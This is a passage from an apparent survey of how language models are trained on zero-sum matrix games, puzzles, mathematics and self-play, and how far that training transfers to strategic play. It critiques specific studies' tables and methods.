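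On the 5×5 matrices, the model does worse than two simple rules. The maximin rule, in which each player picks the action with the best worst case and never randomises, solves 28% of the 5×5 matrices and 72% of the 2×2. Giving every action the same probability solves 4% of the 5×5, slightly more than the model does.

However, the lack of names may not be the only reason for the drop. The classic games the paper mentions, such as the prisoner's dilemma and battle of the sexes, have equilibria in which nobody randomises, so naming an action for each player is enough. The anonymous task requires probabilities for both players in a strict format. The format alone can ruin a score, as it did for Qwen3-32B, a larger model that gave readable answers only 8% of the time and solved almost nothing.

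A cleaner test keeps the game the same and changes only the wording. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, did this with the prisoner's dilemma, using four open models that chose without reasoning first. The three larger models cooperated in every round, and in nearly every round after the researchers removed the game's name. When the researchers also replaced the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square", cooperation fell to between 36% and 52%. Like Qwen3.5-9B, these models were responding to more than the payoffs, but familiar words kept them away from the equilibrium, whereas familiar games seem to have helped Qwen3.5-9B find it.

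Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also generated 48 random 2×2 games with neutral labels, not all of them zero-sum. The best of the four models, Qwen2.5-72B, played close to an equilibrium in 42% of the games, while Llama-3-70B did so in none. No model came close to equilibrium in the twelve games where the only equilibrium requires randomising.

### Imitating a solver or learning from a score

Nie and colleagues trained the model in two ways, using only 2×2 and 3×3 matrices. For SFT, they computed an exact equilibrium of each matrix by linear programming and trained the model to reproduce it. They also trained it with GRPO, using a reward of 1 minus the scaled exploitability. A program can calculate this reward from the matrix and the model's answer, without needing a precomputed equilibrium.

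They ran each method three times and tested the results on 50 matrices of each size. The table gives average success rates as percentages. "Best of 4" means the model answered four times and the scorer kept the answer with the lowest exploitability.

| Size | Untrained, best of 4 | SFT, best of 4 | SFT, first answer | Reward, best of 4 | Reward, first answer | Maximin rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
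| 2×2 | 34 | 100 | 100 | 85 | 77 | 72 |
| 3×3 | 18 | 97 | 84 | 66 | 50 | 74 |
| 4×4 | 20 | 78 | 49 | 50 | 31 | 38 |
| 5×5 | 2 | 61 | 33 | 37 | 21 | 28 |
| 6×6 | 2 | 50 | 23 | 29 | 11 | 28 |
| 7×7 | 0 | 32 | 12 | 18 | 7 | 10 |

SFT worked very well on the matrix sizes used in training. The model's perfect score on 2×2 matrices is strong evidence that it learned to randomise, since about a third of random 2×2 matrices have no equilibrium without randomising. SFT also raised success on 5×5 matrices, which are larger than those used in training, from 2% to 61%. Llama-3-8B, a model from another company, also reached 61% after the same training.

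Training on the reward was much less reliable than SFT. The three runs scored 58%, 40% and 14% on 5×5 matrices, so the average of 37% is a poor predictor of what another run would score. One likely reason is that only SFT shows the model a correct answer every time.

The best-of-four scores also overstate how well both methods would do in a game, where a player has to commit to one answer. On first answers, SFT scores 33% on 5×5 matrices and reward training scores 21%. A program that could use the matrix to pick the best of four answers could also solve the matrix directly. If the SFT model had the same 33% chance on every 5×5 matrix, at least one of four independent tries would succeed on 1 − 0.67⁴ = 80% of them. The actual rate is 61%, so the model probably solves some matrices fairly reliably and others hardly ever.

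Training on small matrices improved results on larger ones, since the untrained model's first answers never succeeded on 5×5 or 7×7. But with one answer each, the SFT model did only about as well as the simple maximin rule. It averaged 29% over the four sizes it hadn't seen, compared with 26% for maximin and 18% for reward training, and with only 50 test matrices per size, a 3-point difference means little. Nie and colleagues write that both training methods beat maximin on 5×5, but that comparison gives the model four tries and the rule one.

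### Why solver answers jump and exploitability doesn't

There is a theoretical reason to expect reward training to cope better with unfamiliar payoffs. Take a fixed pair of strategies and change the matrix from $A$ to $B$, moving no payoff by more than $\delta$. Each $(Aq)_i$ is a weighted average of payoffs, so it moves by at most $\delta$, and so does the largest of them. The same is true of the smallest column average. Exploitability is the difference between these two numbers, so

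$$|E(A,p,q)-E(B,p,q)|\le 2\delta.$$

A solver's answer can change sharply when the payoffs barely change. Nie and colleagues give the example of matching pennies with every payoff multiplied by a small number $\epsilon$. As long as $\epsilon$ is above 0, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads half the time. When $\epsilon$ reaches 0, every strategy is an equilibrium, and many solvers return one that doesn't randomise, such as heads for both players, so the probability of heads jumps from ½ to 1.

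This exact case can't arise in their training, because they rescale every matrix to the same range of payoffs. Similar jumps can, as in this matrix:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1 | ε |

The column player wants the row player to get as little as possible, so they choose the right-hand column. The row player should then choose the bottom row if ε is 0.01 and the top row if ε is −0.01. The solver gives opposite answers to these two almost identical matrices, and SFT trains the model to reproduce both. But choosing the wrong row lowers the row player's payoff by only 0.01, so the exploitability reward is only slightly lower.

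Many zero-sum games also have a range of equilibria, and Leal (2026), in *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, found that the one a solver returns can depend on its algorithm. In Kuhn poker, one algorithm had the first player bluff 18% of the time and another only 7%, though both strategies were very close to equilibrium. SFT would train a model towards only the equilibrium its solver returned, while the exploitability reward would give any equilibrium the maximum reward.

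In practice, the smoother reward hasn't produced a reliable advantage. Nie and colleagues tested models on 8×8 matrices with payoffs drawn from a bell curve instead of evenly from a range of whole numbers. In one run, the reward-trained model solved 83% and the SFT model 50%. When they repeated the test with three runs of each method and 100 matrices, reward training averaged 36%, with a standard deviation of 29 points between runs, and SFT averaged 49%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The theorem guarantees only that a given answer's score changes smoothly, so a trained model may still give a bad answer to an unfamiliar matrix.

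### Small games inside large matrices

Both methods' accuracy falls sharply on larger matrices of the kind used in training. At 12×12, SFT solves about 1% of them. The problem may be too hard, or the model may lose track of a long grid and be unable to write twelve sensible probabilities per player.

To separate these explanations, Nie and colleagues hid 3×3 games inside 12×12 matrices by adding dominated actions. An action is dominated if another action does better whatever the opponent does. Here is the same trick on a smaller scale, with matching pennies hidden in a 3×3 matrix:

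| | Heads | Tails | Extra column |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| **Tails** | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Extra row** | −2 | −2 | −2 |

In every column, the extra row is worse for the row player than either other row, so we can delete it. In the remaining rows, the column player loses 2 by playing the extra column, which is more than they ever lose by playing heads or tails, so we can delete that too. This leaves matching pennies, with the same equilibrium as before.

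The SFT model solved 95% of the 3×3 games hidden this way in 12×12 matrices, and 97% of those hidden in 20×20 matrices. In a single run, the reward-trained model solved 90% and 76%. The untrained model solved none at 12×12. So the trained models can read a large grid and write a long answer. In another test, the researchers added irrelevant text to ordinary 3×3 problems until they were as long as 12×12 ones, and the success rate was still 83%.

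Dense 12×12 matrices, in which the extra actions matter, require much more calculation. In a 2×2 matrix with top row $a,b$ and bottom row $c,d$, if there is no equilibrium without randomising, the row player chooses the top row with probability

$$p=\frac{d-c}{a-b-c+d},$$

which makes both columns equally good for the opponent. In a larger matrix, we also have to work out which actions to use at all. A player with three actions has 7 possible sets of them to mix over, and a player with twelve has 4,095. Linear programming avoids checking every set, but it takes many steps of exact arithmetic, which a model would have to carry out in some form.

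It's less clear that the models solved the hidden games by recognising dominated actions. As a control, Nie and colleagues put the same 3×3 blocks in the top-left corner of otherwise random matrices, and success at 12×12 fell to 6% for SFT and 2% for reward training. They take this as evidence that the models weren't just finding a familiar block. But random padding changes the equilibrium, so a model that solved the corner block and ignored the rest would fail this control. It would still pass the main test if the hidden games sit in the same corner. Scattering the original three rows and columns across the grid would help to show whether the models were doing this.

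The padding also makes the pass mark easier to reach, because the score is divided by the range of payoffs, which the padding widens. In the example above, the range grows from 2 to 4, so showing heads 80% of the time now scores 0.075 and passes. The maximin rule never picks a padded action, so it should pass at least as often as it does on ordinary 3×3 matrices, where it passes 74% of the time.

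The answer format causes separate problems, but fixing it isn't enough to make the model solve dense matrices. Training on matrices from 3×3 to 5×5 raised SFT's best-of-four success on 7×7 matrices from 32% to 62%, but none of the model's 12×12 answers were readable. Another version, trained to write out its working before answering, gave readable answers for 93% of 12×12 matrices but solved only 4%.

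### Reordering and rescaling

If two rows or two columns of a payoff matrix swap places, a correct method should swap their probabilities too. Adding the same amount to every payoff, or multiplying them all by a positive number, should leave the probabilities unchanged, because every best reply stays the same. Neural networks designed to solve games often guarantee the reordering property, as in *Turbocharging Solution Concepts* (2022). A language model receives the matrix as text and has no such guarantee.

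The trained model's reward changed by 0.019 to 0.054 on average after random reordering, and by 0.029 to 0.044 after shifting and rescaling. Nie and colleagues describe these changes as near zero and treat them as evidence of "genuine algorithmic behavior". The changes are small, but rewards only run from 0.5 to 1 and an answer must score above 0.9 to count as a success, so a change of 0.05 could turn a pass into a fail. Some of the change may also come from randomness in the model's answers.

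The tests are evidence that the model doesn't rely heavily on where numbers appear in the grid. They can't show that it computes equilibria, because a player who chose every action with equal probability would pass them perfectly. A player using the maximin rule would also pass them perfectly, except when there are ties.

### Other games and actual opponents

All these matrices are zero-sum, so the experiment varies the size of the game much more than its type. In *Strategy, Not Payoffs*, Caiata, Pulyassary and colleagues (2026) varied the type. For each of 49 small models, they trained a separate copy on the equilibria of each of 15 classic games, with the names removed, and tested every copy on the other 14 games. The combination of training game and test game explained 77% of the variation in transfer, and the choice of model only 3%. Training on the prisoner's dilemma improved play in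 Deadlock, where the self-interested action is also always best. It made no meaningful difference in Harmony, where the cooperative action is always best, and some other combinations made play worse. Random matrices may teach a more general method than a single classic game does, but success on larger zero-sum matrices is weak evidence that a model will play better in a stag hunt or a negotiation.

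There is also no opponent in Nie and colleagues' training. They considered having the model compete against itself, but proved that a simple way of doing this would teach it nothing. Suppose that each answer $y$ contains strategies for both players, and that GRPO scores it once as the row player, with reward $r$, and once as the column player, with reward $-r$. If all these rewards go into one group, their average is zero, and the two updates from the same answer cancel exactly:

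$$\frac{r}{\sigma}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)+\frac{-r}{\sigma}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=0,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The proof doesn't apply when the two sides write their own separate moves, as in the self-play training by Liu and colleagues.

Writing down the right probabilities is also easier than playing them. *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) gave models a version of matching pennies with unequal stakes and asked for a single choice. The models could work out the correct mixture, but their choices over many separate trials didn't follow it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 nearly always chose the action with the higher probability in that mixture. In repeated matching pennies, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that larger models alternated between heads and tails, which gives the right frequencies but is easy to predict. Newer models still don't mix properly,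 though they may not lose much by it. In the card games of *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra varied its answer at only 9% of the points where the equilibrium randomises, but an ideal opponent could win just 0.02 chips a deal by exploiting this.

A model that mixed perfectly would still have learned only part of what a game requires. Against the player who shows heads 80% of the time, the equilibrium strategy averages 0 a round, while always showing tails averages 0.6. To win that much, a player has to notice the habit over several rounds and change strategy, which a model can't practice on a task with one matrix and one answer.

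## How far training on mathematics, code, puzzles and games carries

Zhou and colleagues' economics questions and Nie and colleagues' matrices resemble games, but most single-answer training uses mathematics and code, which don't. If that training also made models better players, developers would gain strategic skill without training for it. The questions are how far training on mathematics and code transfers to strategic games, and whether practice inside games transfers further.

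### Mathematics and code

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a smaller version of Recon's starting model. One copy was trained on mathematics, one on programming, and one on questions from other subjects that need both knowledge and reasoning. Each got 40,000 questions and the same GRPO settings. All three were then tested on 16 benchmarks, including some in medicine, law and finance.

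The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points on mathematics and lost 1.8 points on everything else combined. It improved at code, so the loss came from the knowledge-heavy subjects, where the copy trained on programming also got worse. Oddly, the copy trained on knowledge-heavy questions got worse at them and better at mathematics.

Hu and colleagues explain this by the structure of the reasoning. Mathematics and code both proceed by fixed logical steps, while a legal question may require weighing loosely connected statements. By this explanation, the reasoning in a game like Nim should resemble that in mathematics, but none of the 16 benchmarks is a game. The size of the effect also depends on the model. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics, it gained 6.5 points on mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere.

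They also compared 18 published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the subjects used in training and fell by 3.2 points in other subjects. Ten of the 18 models improved in the subjects used in training, but only six improved in others. Three models lost 23 to 28 points in other subjects, which lowered the average a lot, but the median change was also a loss, of about 2.5 points.

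Training on mathematics may not transfer especially well to other subjects. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, trained models on one of six subjects at a time, going twice through 1,000 questions per subject. Training on questions about tables raised accuracy in the "simulation" category by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics raised it by only 5.0. Mathematics was among the subjects that helped the others least, possibly because the models had already seen so much of it that more taught them little.

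Yang and colleagues use an approximation that shows why transfer can go either way. Let $L_j$ be the loss on subject $j$ (lower is better), and let $g_i$ be the gradient for subject $i$, so that training on $i$ moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta-\eta g_i$. For a small step size $\eta$,

$$L_j(\theta-\eta g_i)\approx L_j(\theta)-\eta\, g_i\cdot g_j.$$

A step on subject $i$ also improves subject $j$ if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, which makes their product positive, and makes subject $j$ worse if they point in opposing directions. The product is the same whichever subject comes first, so a single small step on either subject should help the other equally. Over a whole training run, however, transfer is often unequal. Hu and colleagues, for example, found that mathematics helped code more consistently than code helped mathematics.

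### Logic puzzles and one-player games

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested training on puzzles, which are closer to games, in *Can One Domain Help Others?* They used GRPO to train both the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has only been pre-trained, and the instruct version, which has also been trained to follow instructions. The training set was either 10,000 competition-style mathematics problems or 10,000 rounds of Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

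The puzzles in the test were knights and knaves (working out who is lying) and zebra puzzles (matching people to attributes from clues). HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests. All figures are percentages.

| Model and training | Knights and knaves | Zebra | HumanEval | MBPP | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, untrained | 17.9 | 0.3 | 70.1 | 64.8 | 1.1 |
| Base, mathematics | 26.7 | 21.5 | 82.0 | 39.2 | 0.0 |
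| Base, Countdown | 21.4 | 21.1 | 23.8 | 35.4 | 76.6 |
| Instruct, untrained | 10.1 | 31.5 | 82.9 | 62.8 | 24.4 |
| Instruct, mathematics | 25.0 | 29.7 | 78.1 | 53.6 | 35.3 |
| Instruct, Countdown | 24.3 | 29.4 | 79.9 | 61.2 | 66.9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that training on mathematics helps with puzzles and hurts coding. The knights-and-knaves scores, which rose in all four cases, support the claim about puzzles, but the zebra scores don't. The base model's zebra score jumped from 0.3%, probably because the model learned to produce a readable answer, since training on code raised the same score to 31.2%. The instruct model could already do these puzzles, and training on mathematics made it slightly worse at them. The effect on coding is also mixed, since the base model improved on one programming test but its score on the other collapsed. The researchers found that using a different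 prompt template in testing than in training severely lowers scores, so some of these drops may reflect formatting more than lost skill.

Countdown is the most game-like of these tasks because it requires searching through possible moves. After training on ten thousand mathematics problems, the base model could not play it, but the instruct model improved. Training the instruct model on 2,400 logic puzzles cut its Countdown score from 24.4% to 2.5%. Li and colleagues suspect that the puzzles' rigid format caused the drop.

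*Reasoning Gym*, a library of more than 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers, has a separate category for games. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one of its categories at a time and tested it on others. A dash marks a combination for which they give no transfer figure.

| Tested on | Untrained | After algebra | After algorithms | After logic | After games |
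|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | – | 52.9 | – | 45.6 |
| Arithmetic | 29.6 | 46.1 | 45.2 | – | – |
| Geometry | 0.8 | – | 23.2 | – | 6.8 |
| Cognition | 11.6 | – | – | 24.9 | 24.7 |
| Abstract grid puzzles | 6.5 | 4.2 | – | – | 4.3 |
| **Games** | **8.4** | **9.2** | – | **7.6** | – |

Algebra training raised the games score by 0.8 points and logic training lowered it by 0.8, so neither made much difference. Training on games, however, raised the algebra score by almost 22 points. The games are problems that the model answers once, with no live opponent, so even a large gain in the games score would have been only modest evidence of better strategic play.

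The games may have been too hard for a model this small, so the lack of improvement on them doesn't prove that algebra training is useless for games. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained the model directly on games and tested it on one they had left out, its score rose from 0 to 3.3%. They describe this as a new capability, but with 50 problems and three runs, that is about five correct answers out of 150.

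### Which strategies survive harder problems

*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) studies what a model takes from one task to another, which average scores don't show. It uses a task in which the model's strategy is easy to see. The model gets an output and the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, and has to find inputs that produce that output.

Suppose the function squares each digit and keeps only the last digit of the result, and the output is 496. The 4 must come from 2 or 8, the 9 from 3 or 7, and the 6 from 4 or 6, so the input could be 234 or 876, among others. Pang and Wang call working backwards like this "derivation", and they call guessing whole inputs and checking each one "enumeration". There are 1,000 possible inputs with three digits and ten billion with ten, but derivation takes only one more step for each extra digit.

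The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a variant of GRPO on 50,000 of these problems, each requiring two solutions for an output of four to six digits. On new functions of the same kind, the model got about 90% right and used derivation in 85% of its answers. The researchers then made the problems harder by requiring more solutions, lengthening the outputs, doing both, or using functions that change the length of the string. On the three hardest sets, the model used derivation less than half the time. It got only 6% right with the functions that change the string's length. In most failures, it listed candidates in a loop until it ran out of tokens.

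So the model had learned the better strategy and then dropped it on the problems where enumeration was least likely to work. Its reasoning on the original problems was sound, so it hadn't been getting its rewards through a shortcut.

The remedy was to give half of the training problems exactly one solution. For example, if a function adds 3 to each digit, only 163 can produce 496. These problems look less like the hard tests, which ask for several solutions, and weren't clearly harder than the originals. Still, the model used derivation almost twice as often on the hard tests and got many more of them right.

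Pang and Wang explain this in terms of information. If there are $N$ possible inputs and $S$ of them are correct, the model needs to gain

$$D=\log_2\frac{N}{S}$$

bits to find a correct one. In the squaring example, $N$ is 1,000 and $S$ is 8, so $D$ is about 7 bits. With a single solution it is about 10. Enumeration rules out one candidate at a time, while derivation rules out a large share of them at each step. The more solutions there are, the more often guessing succeeds, so the rewards for the two strategies are closer together. With one solution, the reward favours derivation more clearly. Two other changes that penalise guessing, a lower limit on the length of answers and a ban on certain digits, also made derivation more common.

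The model used derivation most often when three quarters of its training problems had one solution, but it was less accurate than when it trained on an even mix. It made more arithmetic slips and had less practice at finding several solutions.

The benefit partly carried over to mathematics. Across six benchmarks, the untrained model averaged 35.1%, the model trained only on the original problems 35.9%, and the model trained on the even mix 39.8%. Some of the larger gains came from small tests. On one 40-question competition, for example, the model trained on the even mix answered six more questions correctly than the untrained model.

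Enumeration runs into a similar problem in game trees. A model can feasibly list most of the continuations from a late tic-tac-toe position, but not from an early Connect Four position. A model that learned to plan this way in small games could therefore fail in larger ones, even if it played the small games perfectly. Pang and Wang didn't test this with an opponent, but they did try Sokoban, a one-player puzzle about pushing boxes. Training went better when they mixed in puzzles that the model had to solve in close to the minimum number of moves. They acknowledge that the analogy is loose.

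### Guessing what others will guess

Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, measured something closer to strategy: how many steps ahead a model reasons about other players. In their main game, 11 players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. Someone who expects random guesses, averaging 50, chooses 33. Someone who expects the others to reason that way chooses 22. After $k$ steps the choice is

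$$50\times\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k,$$

which approaches the equilibrium of 0. The researchers asked each model to play 100 times and estimated its average number of steps, allowing for players who expect a mixture of less sophisticated opponents. They also changed the target to four thirds of the average, and used a two-player game in which each player has a different multiplier and range.

| Player | Two thirds | Four thirds | Two-player game |
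|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.00 | – |
| OpenAI o1 (reasoning) | 4.42 | 0.95 | 2.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking (reasoning) | 4.00 | 0.00 | 1.94 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.00 | – |
| Gemini Flash Thinking 2.0 (reasoning) | 2.46 | 0.00 | 1.51 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.36 | 1.78 |

Within each company, the model with reasoning training looked further ahead in the two-thirds game. This pattern didn't always hold across companies, since Google's reasoning model scored below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the multiplier rose to four thirds, nearly all the apparent depth disappeared, although the logic is the same except that guesses move up instead of down. Kader and Lee suggest that the models' training data mostly contained versions of the game in which guesses fall. A third game, in which two players each ask for an amount of money and gain a bonus for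 asking for exactly one unit less than the other, also showed no clear split between the two types of model.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of reasoning training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet belong to different generations, so they may also differ in size, pre-training data and other ways. Reasoning models also write more before they answer, which could help by itself.

Reasoning further ahead doesn't always improve play. In a game where the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins, if ten players guess 33 and one guesses 0, the target is 20. That is closer to 33 than to 0, so the player who guessed 0 loses.

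### Playing unseen games after training on games

Self-play training is a natural comparison because the model practises what single-answer training leaves out. Liu and colleagues used self-play to train Qwen3-4B-Base on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game, separately and together. They then tested it against Gemini 2.0 Flash on three games it had not trained on: Snake, Pig (the dice game), and Truth and Deception. The table gives win rates as percentages.

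| Model | Snake | Pig | Truth and Deception | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.8 | 0.2 | 49.6 | 19.2 |
| Instruct model, no game training | 25.2 | 97.6 | 75.5 | 66.1 |
| Trained on tic-tac-toe | 28.1 | 97.6 | 79.9 | 68.5 |
| Trained on Kuhn poker | 27.7 | 98.8 | 81.6 | 69.4 |
| Trained on negotiation | 26.4 | 98.6 | 82.8 | 69.3 |
| Trained on all three | 31.6 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 71.8 |

The model trained on all three games scored about 6 points higher than the instruct model, which had ordinary post-training instead of game training. The gain over the base model was much larger, but the base model could hardly play. In tic-tac-toe, it won 17.5% of its games, while a player moving at random won 24.5%.

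Liu and colleagues argue that different games develop different skills, such as spatial reasoning from tic-tac-toe and probabilistic reasoning from poker. But the three models that each trained on a different game had averages within a point of each other against Gemini, which looks more like a general improvement in following rules and finishing games than a set of separate skills.

The specialists differed much more when they played one another. In Pig, the poker specialist won 91.7% of its games and the negotiation specialist won 1.1%. Yet the negotiation specialist won 98.6% of its Pig games against Gemini, so Gemini must have been a very weak opponent in that game.

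In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen3-4B, which already had reasoning training, so their comparison is less open to this problem. They trained it through self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. They then tested it on games it hadn't seen in training, which were Connect Four, Leduc Hold'em (a larger poker game) and a bigger version of Hanabi. The model trained on all three training games improved by 28.7% on Leduc Hold'em and 22.9% on the bigger Hanabi.

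That is probably the best evidence here that practice at games improves play in other games. But each test game is related to, but harder than, one of the training games, so the transfer is fairly near. An invalid move during training also ended the game and lost the model 10 points, while the best result earned at most 4. Some of the improvement may have come from making fewer invalid moves.

### Mathematics after training on games

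Training on games can also improve a model's mathematics, and researchers have studied this more than transfer to unseen games. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, training on all three games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, from 34.0% to 44.5%. Imitating 25,000 expert game records raised it only to 39.7%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Recon's starting model, gained much less from training on the games, rising from 60.4% to 61.8%, and imitating the game records lowered its score. Models that have already had a lot of reasoning training seem to gain less.

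Liu and colleagues looked for a mechanism by asking GPT-4.1 to label the reasoning in game records and mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the game records and 71% of the solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the game records but only 28% of the solutions. The similar rates for case analysis are consistent with transfer, but mathematics problems often call for case analysis anyway.

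Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, tried to encourage the kind of reasoning that carries over. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same three games, but GPT-4 also rated the model's reasoning. If $A$ is the usual score for winning or losing, relative to what that player normally gets, they replaced it with

$$A'=A\varphi+0.2\,\psi.$$

The rating $\varphi$ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for general reasoning ("compare the expected values") than for rules of thumb about one game ("King beats Queen"). The other rating, $\psi$, runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the reasoning deepens and adapts as the game goes on.

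An awkward side effect of the formula is that a high $\varphi$ also increases the penalty when the model loses, because $A$ is then negative. General reasoning is therefore rewarded more after a win and penalized more after a loss, while game-specific reasoning is affected little by either.

The trained model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 20%, or three more correct answers out of 30. On HumanEval it gained about 10 points. Feng and colleagues tested mathematics, general reasoning and code, but no unseen games, where rules of thumb about Kings and Queens may be what a player needs. Liu and colleagues had reported that their method raised a model's score on AMC-23, another competition, from 42.4% to 61.6%. When Feng and colleagues reran it with the published code, the trained model scored 45% and the untrained model 50%. That difference is only two answers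 out of 40, but the rerun doesn't confirm the original gain.

Yuan and colleagues' results are mixed too. Their model trained on all three games raised its average score across seven benchmarks from 60.7% to 62.8%, but its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 39.4% to 34.9%. All four of their game-trained models did worse on that test than the untrained model, as did one trained with Liu and colleagues' method. Yuan and colleagues instead emphasise that game-trained models did better when several copies worked on a question together. The largest gain on GPQA-Diamond in that setting was 7.6%.

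### Mathematics and games on the same tests

To find out whether single-answer problems or games are better training for playing games, we need to train the same model on each and test it on the same games. Lyu, Xu and colleagues did this in *GIFT* (2026) with Qwen2.5-Instruct models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, training each on mathematics, matrix games, tic-tac-toe or Who's the Spy. In Who's the Spy, four players describe a secret word, and three of them try to vote out the fourth, whose word is slightly different.

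Each cell below gives the success rates, in percent, of the 1.5B model and then the 7B model. Bold marks the task the model trained on. The models played tic-tac-toe and Who's the Spy against Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each game score comes from 100 rounds.

| Training | Matrix games | Tic-tac-toe | Who's the Spy | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 / 40 | 1 / 40 | 2 / 25 | 17.2 / 54.6 |
| Mathematics | 21 / 39 | 4 / 31 | 9 / 18 | **43.2 / 58.4** |
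| Matrix games | **44 / 64** | 34 / 23 | 14 / 27 | 19.2 / 58.2 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 32 / 57 | **75 / 78** | 21 / 33 | 22.4 / 49.8 |
| Who's the Spy | 21 / 43 | 0 / 38 | **33 / 37** | 19.2 / 55.6 |

Training on mathematics raised the smaller model's scores in all three games, by 8 points on average. It lowered the larger model's scores in all three, by 5.7 points on average, but the standard error was about 3.8, so that loss could be chance. The smaller model's gain is probably real, but it may come from more readable answers rather than better strategy. Before training, the model chose an equilibrium action in only 7% of matrix games, even though guessing between two actions would often succeed, so many of its answers may have been unreadable.

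Training on tic-tac-toe transferred better than training on mathematics. On the two games that neither version had trained on, the tic-tac-toe model scored 11 to 18 points higher at both model sizes. That difference is too large to be explained by the limited number of rounds, though another training run might give a different result. Models trained on Who's the Spy did only about as well as the mathematics models on matrix games and tic-tac-toe, so practice against opponents isn't enough by itself to transfer better than mathematics.

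The matrix games count as single-answer training by the definition used here, since the model picks one action and is graded on it. Training on them raised the smaller model's success at tic-tac-toe from 1% to 34% but lowered the larger model's from 40% to 23%. The training data may partly explain the drop. Lyu and colleagues multiplied some payoff tables by −1 and write that this preserves the equilibria, but it reverses every player's preferences. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, it moves the equilibrium from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. If the grading program kept the old answer, it rewarded the wrong action in those games.

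Training a model on several tasks together can also make it worse at one of them. The 7B model won 78% of its tic-tac-toe games after training on tic-tac-toe alone, but only 27% after training on a mixture of mathematics and all three games, which was fewer than before any training. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to conflicting gradients, and propose updating the model on one task at a time, in rotation, instead of pooling the tasks. This raised the 7B model's win rate to only 36%. It worked much better for the 1.5B model, which won 80% of its games, up from 28% with pooling.

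The paper's headline comparison overstates how much training on games improves general ability. The paper reports that the 7B model averaged 42.0% on four general benchmarks after mathematics training, and 57.4% after training on mathematics and games in rotation. But the four scores it lists for the mathematics model average 52.5%, so the difference is about 5 points, not 15.

The two kinds of training also used unequal amounts of compute. Each run had up to 250 updates and sampled 16 attempts at a time. An attempt at a mathematics problem is one answer, but a game of tic-tac-toe can take five answers from the model plus the opponent's replies. None of these studies compares textbook training with game training at equal compute on the same unseen games. Lyu and colleagues could come close to that comparison by training the mathematics model on as many generated tokens as the tic-tac-toe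 model, repeating each run a few times, and testing both models on a game such as Connect Four.

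## From one answer to a sequence of moves

Single-answer training improves answers to similar questions much more reliably than it improves play. A question usually contains all the information needed to answer it, and the task ends when the model answers. In a game, the model has to work out some of the information for itself, and each choice affects what it faces next.

### One turn, step by step

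Suppose a model has played eight rounds against the same opponent. In each round, both players choose A or B at the same time. The table gives the model's payoffs.

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Model plays A** | 3 | 6 |
| **Model plays B** | 5 | 1 |

The model first has to read the history and find that the opponent played A in, say, six of the eight rounds. It then has to estimate what the opponent will do next. If the opponent has steady habits, 75% for A is a reasonable estimate. Playing A is then worth 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 6 = 3.75 on average, and playing B is worth 4, so the model should choose B. It has to write "B" in a form the game program accepts. After the opponent moves, the model has to update its estimate before the next round.

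A textbook exercise would usually state that the opponent plays A 75% of the time and ask for the best reply. This gives practice in choosing a reply, but not in reading the history or estimating how often the opponent plays A. Those steps matter here because A and B are equally good replies when the opponent plays A about 71% of the time. A model that estimated 65% instead of 75% would choose the wrong action even if its arithmetic were correct.

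Models can also struggle to produce a legal move. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to play tic-tac-toe and found that it needed a list of the legal moves in the prompt to do well.

Models also have trouble learning from earlier games. In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) had people and language-model agents repeatedly play three games, including a small version of Othello. Beginners at Othello tend to flip as many discs as they can, which often leaves them with poor moves later. The people shifted fairly steadily away from this greedy play. The agents had software for learning from experience, but their gains were noisy and often didn't last.

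### How mistakes add up

If a model makes the right move 95% of the time, its chance of making 20 right moves in a row is 0.95²⁰, or 36%.

| Right moves | 5 in a row | 10 in a row | 20 in a row | 40 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 1% |
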